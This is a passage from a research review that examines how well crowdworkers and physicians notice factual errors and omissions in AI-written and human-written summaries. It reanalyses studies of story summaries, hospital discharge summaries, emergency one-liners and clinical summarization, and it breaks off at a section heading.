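In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) did ask raters to choose. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions, then edited the results. Some versions were correct, while others contained planted factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. For a question about stress, the version with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

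Raters saw two answers side by side and picked one or declared a tie. The 377 crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A second group of 20 people had master's degrees from English-speaking countries. The paper calls them experts, but they were lay raters on most of the subjects.

The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model with different units. A 400-point lead gives an expected win rate of 91%, counting ties as half a win. The table shows some of the ratings.

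| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Raters with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

The correct answer had an expected win rate of 59% against an answer with about three major errors when crowdworkers judged them, compared with 83% when the raters with master's degrees did. Crowdworkers preferred the long answer with major errors to the short correct one, giving the long answer an expected win rate of 58%. They penalized several major errors about as much as bad grammar.

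Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 better at judging accuracy when it was used as a rater, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgments. A separate question about accuracy should have helped if the workers had noticed the errors but cared more about length or style. The result therefore suggests that they often missed the errors or did not recognize them as errors.

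Finding factual errors was in one respect harder than checking a summary, because raters had no source to consult. Some planted errors were invented names, which a reader could hardly spot without a search. The second group also judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings are much less precise.

### Errors in summaries of short stories

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence about summaries. They collected 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and had AI models write three summaries of each. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, so a rater could read both in a few minutes. A summary counted as unfaithful if it misrepresented a detail of the story or added one that the story did not support. Raters were to ignore general commentary on the story's themes.

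The researchers first compared workers from Mechanical Turk with workers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Four people from each site judged whether each summary was faithful, and a summary passed if at least three of them said yes. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. The researchers, judging the summaries themselves, passed 45%.

These figures appear to describe only 33 of the summaries. The appendix gives the same 64% and 45% for a subset of that size, whereas the authors passed 55% of the full 96. After merging several rounds of checking, Subbiah and colleagues counted 25 of the 33 as unfaithful. The Mechanical Turk workers would then have caught at most one of the 25, the Upwork workers 12 and the authors 18. The choice of workers made a large difference. Mechanical Turk workers did poorly in Wu and Aji's experiment, but that may not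 be true of lay raters in general.

### Checking one sentence at a time

For the main experiment, the researchers hired three Upwork workers who had passed a short test. Each worker judged every sentence of all 96 summaries and gave a written reason for each sentence they marked as unfaithful. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two workers marked the same sentence. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85.

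Three of the authors independently judged each summary as a whole instead of accepting these labels as correct. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict. Before discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of summaries, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

The researchers also tried having GPT-4 list possible inconsistencies between each story and its summary. Three new Upwork workers said whether they agreed with each one before judging the summary. This method caught many real errors but also led workers to accept false ones. In one story, a woman curses a man through his daughter. GPT-4 flagged the summary for calling the daughter a victim of the curse, and workers agreed that this was an error, even though the daughter says that the woman cursed her to her present life.

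The authors reviewed the results and removed such false alarms. The final list contained 60 unfaithful summaries out of 96.

| Method | Agreement among raters | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork workers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 (58%) | 0 |
| Authors, whole summary | 0.27 before discussion | 43 (72%) | 0 |
| Upwork workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 50 (83%) | 15 |

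The method with the highest agreement found the fewest unfaithful summaries. The agreement scores are not strictly comparable, since one is for sentences and the others are for whole summaries. The zeros for false alarms occur because the researchers included in their list everything that the first two groups had marked.

The figure of 60 may still be too low. The sentence-by-sentence workers and the authors marked 24 of the same summaries as unfaithful, so Pólya's proofreading formula gives an estimate of 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63 unfaithful summaries. If both groups tended to miss the same subtle errors, the true number would be higher.

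Some of the missed errors changed the meaning of the story. In one story, the narrator kills his date and eats her heart, as he has done every year, but a summary described him as dreaming "of finding love on Valentine's Day". The workers who checked summaries sentence by sentence missed this error, although Subbiah and colleagues consider it obvious once pointed out. Other errors were trivial, such as saying that aliens abducted a man from his car when the story never mentions a car. The list does not separate the two kinds, so it cannot show how often raters missed an error that would matter to a reader.

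### Why agreement does not prove detection

Agreement between raters can fall as detection improves. Suppose 100 summary sentences contain ten errors, five obvious and five subtle. If two raters both find only the obvious errors, they agree perfectly but detect just 50%. If one rater instead finds errors 1 to 8 and the other finds errors 3 to 10, their agreement beyond chance falls to 0.73, but each detects 80% and together they find all ten.

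At least three of the four Mechanical Turk workers who judged the story summaries called nearly every summary faithful, so they mostly agreed with each other but were mostly wrong. The authors' initial agreement was low, partly because each had noticed something the others had not. They then discussed these differences and produced a longer list of errors.

Selecting raters for agreement can therefore favor the wrong people. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers for attention, skill and stamina and kept 12. When rating how well summaries captured the important points, the 12 agreed with each other more than three researchers did on the same task. But on another set of summaries, their judgments matched experts' less well than Zhang and colleagues had expected, and the team recommends further training in correctness.

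Raters asked for one verdict on a whole summary may also call it faithful when only most of it is. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five AI models to judge each sentence in four existing collections of summaries, where each summary already had a single faithful-or-unfaithful label. If the original raters had followed the strict definition, under which one unfaithful sentence makes a summary unfaithful, their labels should have tracked the worst sentence in each summary. In two collections, the labels correlated more strongly with the average sentence score than with the worst, according to all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five.

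In the collection with the most disputed labels, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labeled faithful. In a sample, a human reviewer confirmed that 22 of 28 flagged sentences were unfaithful. In another collection, the models flagged far fewer summaries, and the reviewer confirmed only five of ten flagged sentences. Raters with different levels of expertise labeled these collections, so lay raters may not be the only ones who miss errors.

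Lay raters can do much better under favorable conditions. In the 2020 paper *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, paid crowdworkers checked short news summaries one sentence at a time. They had to explain each decision and pass hidden tests, and $0.85 of a possible $1.00 in pay depended on passing. Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority decided.

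Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, later had two AI models check 235 of these summaries. Two authors then reviewed the 41 summaries on which the models and the original labels did not all agree. They found unsupported content in 16 of the 17 disputed summaries that the crowdworkers had passed, and cleared six that the crowdworkers had failed. By this revised count, 132 summaries were unfaithful, and the crowdworkers had caught 116 of them (88%).

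That figure is probably too high, because nobody reviewed the summaries that the models and workers agreed on. The reviewers also saw the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, as GPT-4's suggestions swayed the Upwork workers. Even so, the result is far better than in the story experiment. The news summaries averaged only 49 words and their articles 383, and journalists state facts more plainly than fiction writers do.

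### What many lay raters achieve together

When individual raters miss most errors, a larger group may still find them. *Real-World Summarization* used 120 short AI-written hotel highlights, such as a sentence recommending a hotel for its nearby shopping mall. Thirty people judged each highlight against the hotel's description. After the researchers excluded everyone who had missed a very prominent planted fabrication, 19 to 22 judgments remained for each highlight. The researchers used the percentage of raters who saw an error instead of a majority vote.

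This percentage contained useful information. It had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the output of a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. But it also had a correlation of 0.63 with a count of how many of the highlight's words appeared in the description. A missing "not" barely changes such a count, so raters may partly have been reacting to unfamiliar wording. The study had no independent list of errors, so these correlations do not show what share of errors the raters caught.

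Flagging a summary when a few raters report an error catches more errors than requiring a majority, even when some reports are false alarms. Suppose each of 20 independent raters reports an error 20% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is not. If three reports were enough to flag a summary, the group would catch 79% of flawed summaries and wrongly flag 8% of sound ones. A group of any size will still miss an error that none of its members can recognize.

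False alarms can be much more common than 5%. In a second part of the hotel study, 124 crowdworkers marked the words they thought were wrong, and two people checked each highlight. Only 24% passed both attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. When specialists at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked a statement as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source. Long medical and legal documents would make this problem worse.

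### Lay raters and omissions

All these experiments tested whether lay raters could find false or unsupported statements. None of the ten kinds of error in the study by Hosking and colleagues was a missing fact. A story summary could leave out the ending and still count as faithful, and hotel highlights are meant to leave things out. No published study appears to have given lay raters summaries with known omissions and counted how many of the omissions they missed.

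The closest evidence is an experiment on answers to questions about news articles. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight carefully selected crowdworkers read each article and judged whether an answer was complete or was missing minor, major or all relevant information. They also listed the missing sentences and explained their decisions. Five workers judged each answer, and 67% of their judgments were "complete". Their agreement on whether an answer was complete, corrected for chance, was only 0.33.

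The explanations show that noticing an omission and judging its importance are separate steps. In one example, several workers pointed out that an answer left out information about Sherpas who might not return to work, but they disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major. Scores alone would have suggested that some workers had noticed more than others.

The study cannot show how many omissions the workers missed, because nobody had listed what each answer should contain. Workers called 81% of GPT-4's answers complete but only 70% of human experts' answers. GPT-4 may have left out less, or its omissions may have been harder to notice. Omissions are probably harder to judge in a summary, because the rater has no question showing what information to look for and has to decide what matters in the whole source.

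Readers sometimes notice gaps when they have the original at hand. *Paper Plain* (2022) describes a reading tool that placed short plain-language summaries beside medical papers. Some users said the summaries left out details they wanted, such as the percentage of patients who recovered from an operation. These were users' own remarks, so they don't show how many gaps went unnoticed.

Ratings may also fail to show that a summary has left its readers less well informed. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language medical summaries, cites earlier research by Guo and colleagues in which people understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones but rated the two similarly. Omissions are only one possible reason for the difference in understanding. But testing what readers have learned can reveal gaps they haven't noticed.

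## Discharge summaries that physicians liked equally despite unequal error counts

Physicians know which missing facts could hurt a patient, so they might catch omissions that lay raters overlook. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024; published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025), physicians listed the errors in pairs of summaries and chose the summary they preferred. We can therefore compare their preferences with error counts for the same texts.

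### Who looked for errors

The researchers randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). For each stay, they took the narrative part of the discharge summary, where the patient's physician described why the patient came in and what happened during the stay. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, write its own narrative from the other notes.

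The researchers left out hospital stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes because these exceeded the limit of the model they had first planned to use. This removed 4,831 stays and left 6,189. The results may therefore not apply to long, complicated records.

Of the 22 reviewers, 14 were hospitalists, who care for hospital inpatients and write these summaries. The other eight were physicians who usually receive the summaries, three in primary care and five in nursing facilities. The researchers did not tell reviewers who had written each narrative, but the physician-written narratives contained more abbreviations and more redacted personal details, which may have revealed their source.

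Two hospitalists separately checked both narratives for each stay against the full notes. They listed omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations, and scored each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). All the hospitalists had practiced on two other stays, and eight had needed retraining. Another researcher then merged the two lists, counting an error once if both hospitalists had reported it and averaging its harm scores. An error that only one hospitalist reported stayed on the list, and the published method includes no step to remove false alarms.

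During the same review, the hospitalists rated each narrative's quality and said which one in the pair they preferred, if either. Two of the other physicians also rated each pair, but the researchers did not ask them to list errors. So each pair received four preferences, two of them from physicians who had searched for errors.

### Twice as many omissions, similar quality scores

The table shows the averages per narrative. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

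| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 | <0.001 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | <0.001 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Fabrications | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 | <0.001 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 | <0.001 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 | 0.019 |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
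| Overall potential for harm (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 | <0.001 |

The model's narratives had 60% more errors than the physicians' and twice as many omissions. Omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in errors. Yet the model's narratives scored only 0.1 points lower on overall quality, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

By this count, physicians fabricated about as often as the model did. Williams and colleagues suggest that some of the physicians' statements counted as fabrications may have been true, because the physician writing the summary may have known things that weren't in the notes. Others may have been mistakes.

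### Whether the preference was really equal

The 2025 journal version concludes that reviewers preferred the two kinds of narrative equally. The counts by group in the 2024 preprint make this doubtful.

| Reviewers | Listed errors? | Preferred physician's | Preferred model's | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalists | Yes | 104 (52%) | 64 (32%) | 32 (16%) |
| Primary care physicians | No | 39 (52%) | 28 (37%) | 8 (11%) |
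| Nursing facility physicians | No | 52 (42%) | 51 (41%) | 22 (18%) |
| All | | 195 (49%) | 143 (36%) | 62 (16%) |

The conclusion rests on a chi-square test with a p-value of 0.27. Recalculating the test from these counts shows that it compares the three groups of reviewers with one another. It found no significant difference between the groups' preferences, but it did not test whether reviewers as a whole favored the physicians' narratives.

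Direct comparisons of the two kinds of narrative, however, suggest a modest preference for the physicians' narratives. Reviewers favored the physician's narrative in 58% of the 338 choices that were not ties. If the choices were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. The evidence is weaker than that because four reviewers judged each pair and each reviewer judged many pairs, so the choices were not fully independent.

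UCSF's *GPT-4-DCS* (2025), led by two of the study's authors, proposes letting physicians start from a draft written by the model. Its discussion of the risks cites the claim of "equal preference" and the same chi-square test. The proposal also requires physicians to review every draft.

### Missed errors or discounted errors

The hospitalists had listed errors themselves, so they noticed at least some of them. Excluding ties, they chose the physician's narrative 62% of the time, and they gave it a higher average quality score (4.04, compared with 3.76 for the model's). Chance would produce such an uneven split in their choices only about 3% of the time, even if the two hospitalists reviewing each stay had always agreed, which would halve the number of independent choices.

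The hospitalists preferred the model's narrative, or had no preference, in 48% of their judgments. These judgments do not necessarily show that they discounted errors they had noticed, because the model's narrative did not always have more errors. Error counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 2.54 for the model and 1.94 for the physicians.

Suppose the two error counts for each stay were independent and followed a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts that vary widely, with the published averages and standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the physician's narrative would then have fewer errors in about 56% of stays and the model's in about 29%, with ties in the other 15%. The hospitalists' preferences were 52% for the physician's narrative, 32% for the model's and 16% ties, which is close to what we would see if they had always picked the narrative with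 fewer errors.

The match could be a coincidence. If stays that are hard to summarize tend to produce more errors in both narratives, the physician's narrative would have fewer errors somewhat more than 56% of the time. The totals also don't show whether hospitalists chose the narrative with fewer errors in any pair. Williams and colleagues would need to report, for each pair, which narrative had more errors and which one each hospitalist chose. Without that, the hospitalists' choices are weak evidence of discounting.

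Excluding ties, the other physicians chose the physician's narrative 54% of the time, while the hospitalists chose it 62% of the time. Listing errors may have made the hospitalists give errors more weight, as it seemed to for the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues. But chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The groups also had different jobs, and people who write discharge summaries may value different things from those who read them.

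The primary care physicians had not listed errors either, yet they chose the physician's narrative 58% of the time, almost as often as the hospitalists did. Most of the gap came from the nursing facility physicians, who were evenly split, but there were only five of them. A better test would randomly assign similar physicians to list errors or not before choosing.

The nursing facility physicians provide the best evidence that readers notice omissions but discount them. They rated the model's narratives as less comprehensive than those written by physicians (3.95 vs. 4.18), but more concise (4.18 vs. 3.62) and more coherent (4.15 vs. 3.89). Their overall quality scores slightly favored the model (3.89 vs. 3.67, p = 0.054). They seem to have noticed that the model's narratives covered less and decided that better readability made up for it, which may be reasonable for someone who has to read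 many summaries.

They may also have underestimated how much was missing. The difference in their comprehensiveness scores was 0.23 points, about half the hospitalists' 0.47. A physician who doesn't check the notes can see that one narrative is less detailed than another but may not realize that both omit an instruction such as the one about Mrs. K.'s lisinopril.

The hospitalists probably missed some errors too. One could estimate how many from the overlap between their two lists, but the paper's main results give only the merged totals. If each hospitalist independently found half the errors, the merged list would contain three-quarters of them, and the model's narratives would average 3.9 errors. Each hospitalist would also have known about only two-thirds of the errors on the merged list when choosing. Their preferences could therefore reflect both errors they missed and errors they noticed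 but discounted.

### Low average harm and a few grave omissions

Williams and colleagues argue that most of the errors were minor, which would make discounting them more reasonable. On their scale, an error scores 1 if it could cause distress or inconvenience and 2 if it could lead to additional treatment. The average error scored 1.35 in the model's narratives and 1.34 in the physicians'. The model's narratives scored higher on overall potential for harm, perhaps because they contained more errors, but their average was still below 1. The researchers doubt that the half-point difference matters much clinically, since health workers interpret such scales differently.

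Despite the low average, eleven errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Ten of these were omissions, though omissions made up only 55% of all errors. Omissions were also more harmful on average, scoring about 1.7, compared with about 1 for inaccuracies and fabrications.

Asgari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in consultation notes, where omissions were less often major than hallucinations. Their sentence-by-sentence count probably included many small omissions, which may partly explain the difference.

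The model's extra omissions do not seem to have been especially dangerous. Although the model omitted twice as much as the physicians, five omissions scored 4 or more in its narratives and five in theirs. This supports the researchers' view that most of the additional errors were minor. But with so few grave omissions, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the model and the physicians.

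The overall harm scores did not fully reflect these grave errors. No physician's narrative received an overall score of 4 or more, although five individual omissions in those narratives did. If an omission could lead to permanent harm, the narrative containing it should arguably score at least as high as the omission. One hospitalist may have reported a grave omission that the other missed, in which case averaging their overall scores would have lowered the result. Alternatively, the hospitalists may have scored each narrative on their general impression.

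Preferences give grave errors even less weight, because an omission that could cause permanent harm and a clumsy paragraph can each lose a summary at most one choice per reviewer.

### Equal totals from opposite faults

Studies at other hospitals have also found that AI-written and physician-written summaries received similar total scores, but for different reasons. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital. Two of eight clinicians rated each pair without knowing who had written which summary. Summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians'.

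The clinicians gave the model's summaries a lower median score for completeness (4.5 compared with 5) and a higher one for conciseness (5 compared with 4.5). Scores for correctness did not differ significantly. The researchers added the three scores together, so half a point more for conciseness would offset half a point less for completeness. Both kinds of summary had a median total of 14 out of 15.

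When asked separately whether they would trust a summary for routine clinical use, both clinicians said yes to 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's, a difference that the total did not show. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Missing content may explain some of this difference, but Mehri and colleagues note that the clinicians may also have recognized and distrusted the model's style.

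The clinicians reported no fabrications, but they did not have the patients' full records. They could have noticed a medically implausible statement, but a plausible fabrication would have looked like any other fact.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse combination of faults at NYU Langone Health in New York. Resident physicians spent up to three minutes improving each of 200 summaries, half written by AI and half by physicians. Hospitalists then had ten minutes to review each patient's record before comparing the two edited versions on four qualities.

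The AI-based summaries were longer, and the hospitalists judged them more complete. But they judged the physicians' versions to have fewer fabrications in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI-based versions to have fewer in 19, with no difference in the other 129. The combined score across all four qualities did not differ significantly.

So a similar total can mean that the AI-written summary left out more, as in the Dutch study, or that it included more but fabricated more, as in the New York study. Asking physicians separately about completeness and correctness, as a Stanford study also did, can distinguish these cases, but the answers still depend on what raters notice. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), who also worked on the UCSF study, suggest in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too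 little for the residents to catch subtle errors. The hospitalists who compared the results also had ten minutes.

### The reasons emergency physicians gave

Reviewers' written explanations sometimes show whether they noticed a particular error. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) collected such explanations at UCSF in a study of "one-liners", the single sentences that open many emergency notes and sum up a patient's relevant history and reason for coming in.

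For each of 99 emergency visits, researchers compared the treating physician's one-liner with one that GPT-4o wrote from notes on an earlier hospital stay. Twenty-one emergency physicians served as reviewers, with one reviewing each pair. They had the same notes as the model, and these averaged about 5,600 words per patient.

The model's one-liners scored higher than the physicians' on accuracy (4.18 compared with 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 compared with 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 compared with 3.21). The choices were closer, with reviewers preferring the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's sentence 57% of the time, with a plausible range of 46% to 67%, which is consistent with no preference. The choices alone would not have revealed the difference in perceived accuracy of more than three-quarters of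 a point.

Reviewers explained their preference in 55 cases. One chose the model's sentence because it did not invent any medical history, adding that "accuracy matters even if incomplete." This reviewer had noticed an omission but discounted it. Another preferred the physician's sentence because it mentioned a previous drug-resistant urinary infection relevant to the patient's abdominal pain. A third would have seen the patient sooner because the physician's sentence mentioned unstable vital signs.

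Other comments show that a recorded preference can fail to reflect errors and omissions the reviewer noticed. One reviewer noted that two sentences both reported a blood clot in the brain that the final MRI did not seem to show, but had no preference between them. Another noted that each sentence lacked something useful that the other contained. One of those sentences did not mention that a patient with a known clot in a deep vein was not taking blood thinners.

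Several reviewers also cared about the timing of events, which the model sometimes got wrong. In early tests, it presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. Golchini and colleagues reduced these distortions by giving the model three examples of physicians' one-liners for similar patients, but did not eliminate them.

The comments cannot show how many errors reviewers missed, because nobody independently listed the errors in these sentences. The comparison was also unfair to the physicians, who had examined and talked to their patients, while the reviewers judged accuracy against notes written before the visit. Some of the history that reviewers thought a physician had invented may have come from the patient. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 pairs in which the physician and the model had been given different reasons for the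 visit, but they still regard the model's measured advantage as an upper limit.

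## Physicians asked separately about completeness and correctness

When physicians make one overall choice between two summaries, an omission in one can offset a fabrication in the other. Researchers can separate these errors by asking which summary is more complete and which contains less false information. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues asked physicians both questions in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), a Stanford study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2024. The study remains the strongest case for relying on expert comparisons.

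### Three questions about each pair

The researchers first tested eight language models with automatic measures. The best was OpenAI's GPT-4 when its prompt included similar documents and their summaries as examples. They then compared its summaries with human ones on three tasks. The first was to turn the findings of a radiology report into an "impression", the short conclusion for the doctor who ordered the scan. The second was to condense a patient's message into a single question, and the third was to list a patient's main problems from an intensive care progress note. Physicians or other medical experts had written the human summaries, some during routine care.

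Five radiologists judged the radiology reports and five hospitalists judged the other two tasks. Each physician saw the same 100 pairs per task, in random order and without knowing who had written which summary. The researchers also standardized punctuation and capitalization so that formatting would not reveal the author. For each pair, the physicians answered three questions on a five-point scale, with "equal" in the middle:

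- Completeness: "Which summary more completely captures important information?"
- Correctness: "Which summary includes less false information?"
- Conciseness: "Which summary contains less non-important information?"

These conditions made errors relatively easy to find. The progress notes averaged about 1,000 tokens, or at most 750 words, and the other sources were much shorter. The model's summaries averaged between 15 and 47 tokens, depending on the task, so a physician could check every statement. That is rarely possible with the records of a whole hospital stay. The researchers left out a fourth task, summarizing conversations between doctors and patients, because the transcripts were too unwieldy to compare.

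The physicians judged the two summaries equivalent in 45% of cases, the model's better in 36% and the expert's better in 19%. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's summary 65% of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries* (2024), a news article from the university's AI institute, says that physicians preferred the AI's summaries "more often than not", but they did so in only 36% of all cases, well short of half.

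The physicians weren't asked for an overall preference, so these percentages must combine answers to the three questions. A summary could count as superior just for being more concise. The separate scores for each question are more informative. They range from −10 (strong preference for the expert's summary) to +10 (strong preference for the model's). The table gives the average scores, with a measure of the physicians' agreement in brackets (1 is perfect).

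| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | +2.8 (0.45) | +1.7 (0.58) | 0.0 (0.48) |
| Patient questions | +1.6 (0.67) | +0.6 (0.31) | +0.6 (0.21) |
| Progress notes | +2.6 (0.77) | +0.4 (0.74) | +0.6 (0.42) |
| All three | +2.3 (0.63) | +0.8 (0.56) | +0.4 (0.38) |

The model's clearest advantage was in completeness. Length doesn't explain this, because the two kinds of summary were about equally long. Its advantage in correctness was smaller and, for progress notes, could have been due to chance.

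The agreement figures measure the reliability of five physicians' average score, which is higher than the reliability of one physician's score. If the average of five has reliability r, a single physician has reliability r/(5 − 4r). For correctness, this reduces reliability from 0.56 to 0.20 across all tasks and from 0.31 to 0.08 for patient questions. One hospitalist judged all 100 pairs of patient questions equal on correctness, while another's scores favored the model by an average of 2 points. Such short summaries may have contained few errors to disagree about. Even so, a developer who collects one physician's answer per pair, as is common when gathering training data, would get a much noisier signal than this study did.

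### Whether the error analysis agrees

Van Veen and colleagues also reported how often the summaries contained three types of false information. Misinterpretations of ambiguous text appeared in 6% of the model's summaries and 9% of the experts', changed facts in 2% and 4%, and invented facts in 5% and 12%. The first two types are mostly distortions in the sense used here. For example, an expert changed a patient's question about "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage) to one about "diabetic neuropathy", which implies that diabetes caused the neuropathy.

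These rates favor the model, as the physicians' answers on correctness did, and the two results also match in size. If no summary had more than one type of error, 13% of the model's summaries and 25% of the experts' contained false information. A physician who noticed all of it, and called a pair equal when both summaries or neither had an error, would favor the model 12 percentage points more often than the expert. If a slight preference scores 5 and a strong one scores 10, the average would be between 0.6 and 1.2, which is consistent with the actual average of 0.8.

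This match would be better evidence if a separate team counted the errors, but the 2023 paper doesn't report who classified them or how many people checked each summary. If the physicians who judged the summaries also classified the errors, any error they overlooked would be missing from both results.

The researchers did not count omissions, so there is nothing to check the physicians' answers about completeness against. The model's largest advantage, which was in completeness, therefore rests entirely on which summary the physicians thought had captured more.

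The researchers also asked physicians to estimate the harm that the worse summary in a pair could do. They used 27 radiology pairs and 44 progress-note pairs that differed in completeness or correctness according to the first round of judgments. The physicians put the extent of possible harm at 22% for the experts' summaries and 16% for the model's, and the likelihood of harm at 14% and 12%, respectively.

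The results of this analysis also favor the model, but they are not independent of the comparisons. The analysis assumed that pairs the physicians had judged similar carried no risk, so it would have counted no harm if both summaries left out the same drug warning, or if one did and no physician noticed. The question also stated which summary was worse, so the answers could not show that physicians had picked the wrong one in the first round.

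In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) question whether the Stanford design supports the claim that models outperform experts. They also note that much of the research in this field uses intensive care records from a single US hospital. The Stanford study was still thorough by the field's standards. Of the 20 studies that used human evaluators, only six reported blinding and four reported agreement between raters. The Stanford study was the only one of the 30 to assess risks to patients.

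All ten physicians in the Stanford study were authors of the paper. Blinding limits the bias this could cause, but physicians may still guess who wrote a summary. One noticed an invented urinary tract infection in a problem list and wrongly assumed that the model, not the expert, had made it up.

### Different winners in newer studies

The Stanford team chose its models by July 2023. Later studies have used similar questions with longer records, and their results vary.

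*Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries* describes a study of 52 physicians at a Dutch academic hospital. Forty-two of them summarized 50 patient records, and the other ten compared these summaries with a model's without knowing who had written which. Scores for completeness and correctness did not differ significantly between the physicians' summaries and the model's. The model's summaries were less concise (3.0 compared with 3.5 out of 5), yet the evaluators preferred them 57% of the time.

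In the Dutch study of 292 pairs of discharge summaries, Mehri and colleagues adapted their definitions of the three qualities from the Stanford study. Their clinicians scored each summary separately instead of choosing between the two in each pair. The model's summaries scored lower on completeness but not on correctness.

The two clinicians agreed less about the completeness of the model's summaries (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about their correctness (0.93), which suggests that completeness was harder to judge. Agreement about correctness was easy to reach because the clinicians, who did not have the complete records, gave most summaries full or nearly full marks for it. For completeness, one clinician may have missed a gap that the other noticed, or thought it less important. In 34 cases, they also disagreed about whether they would have trusted the model's summary.

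For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British primary care doctors invented 70 patient records, each covering ten visits. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarized it in about 100 words. Three other doctors then rated both summaries with the full record at hand.

The raters thought GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to leave out important information. In 92% of ratings, they agreed that the doctors' summaries avoided superfluous information, compared with 41% for GPT-4's. They scored the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, perhaps because they disliked GPT-4's extra detail. A preference for human work may also have contributed, since the raters guessed a summary's source correctly about 90% of the time and all seven doctors were authors of the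 paper.

In their comments, the raters identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors', or about one for every six summaries. Comments were optional, so the true numbers could be much higher. The UCSF hospitalists, who were told to list every error, reported about one inaccuracy or fabrication per narrative, although those narratives summarized longer records.

Raters labeled only one of the 23 inaccuracies a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. In the record, the doctor increased the dose because the patient had tolerated a lower one, and the blood test that would have shown worsening had not yet been done. In this report's terms, the error is a distortion of cause, and it is easy to miss because the dose did increase and worsening diabetes is a common reason for increasing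 it.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* studied notes that pass emergency patients on to other doctors. The physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on both completeness (4.16 compared with 4.00 out of 5) and correctness (4.90 compared with 4.52). The table shows which side did better in each study.

| Texts | Completeness or omissions | Correctness | Brevity | Overall |
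|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short clinical texts, Stanford | Model | Model | Model, slightly | Not asked |
| 50 Dutch patient records | No clear difference | No clear difference | Physicians | Model preferred 57% of the time |
| 292 Dutch discharge summaries | Physicians | No clear difference | Model | Equal totals |
| 70 simulated primary care records | Model | Similar | Physicians | Physicians, slightly |

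Physicians tended to rate the longer summaries as more complete but less concise. Their correctness ratings rarely favored either side, and we can't determine from the scores alone whether the summaries were about equally accurate or the physicians missed many of the differences.

### The winner depends on the question

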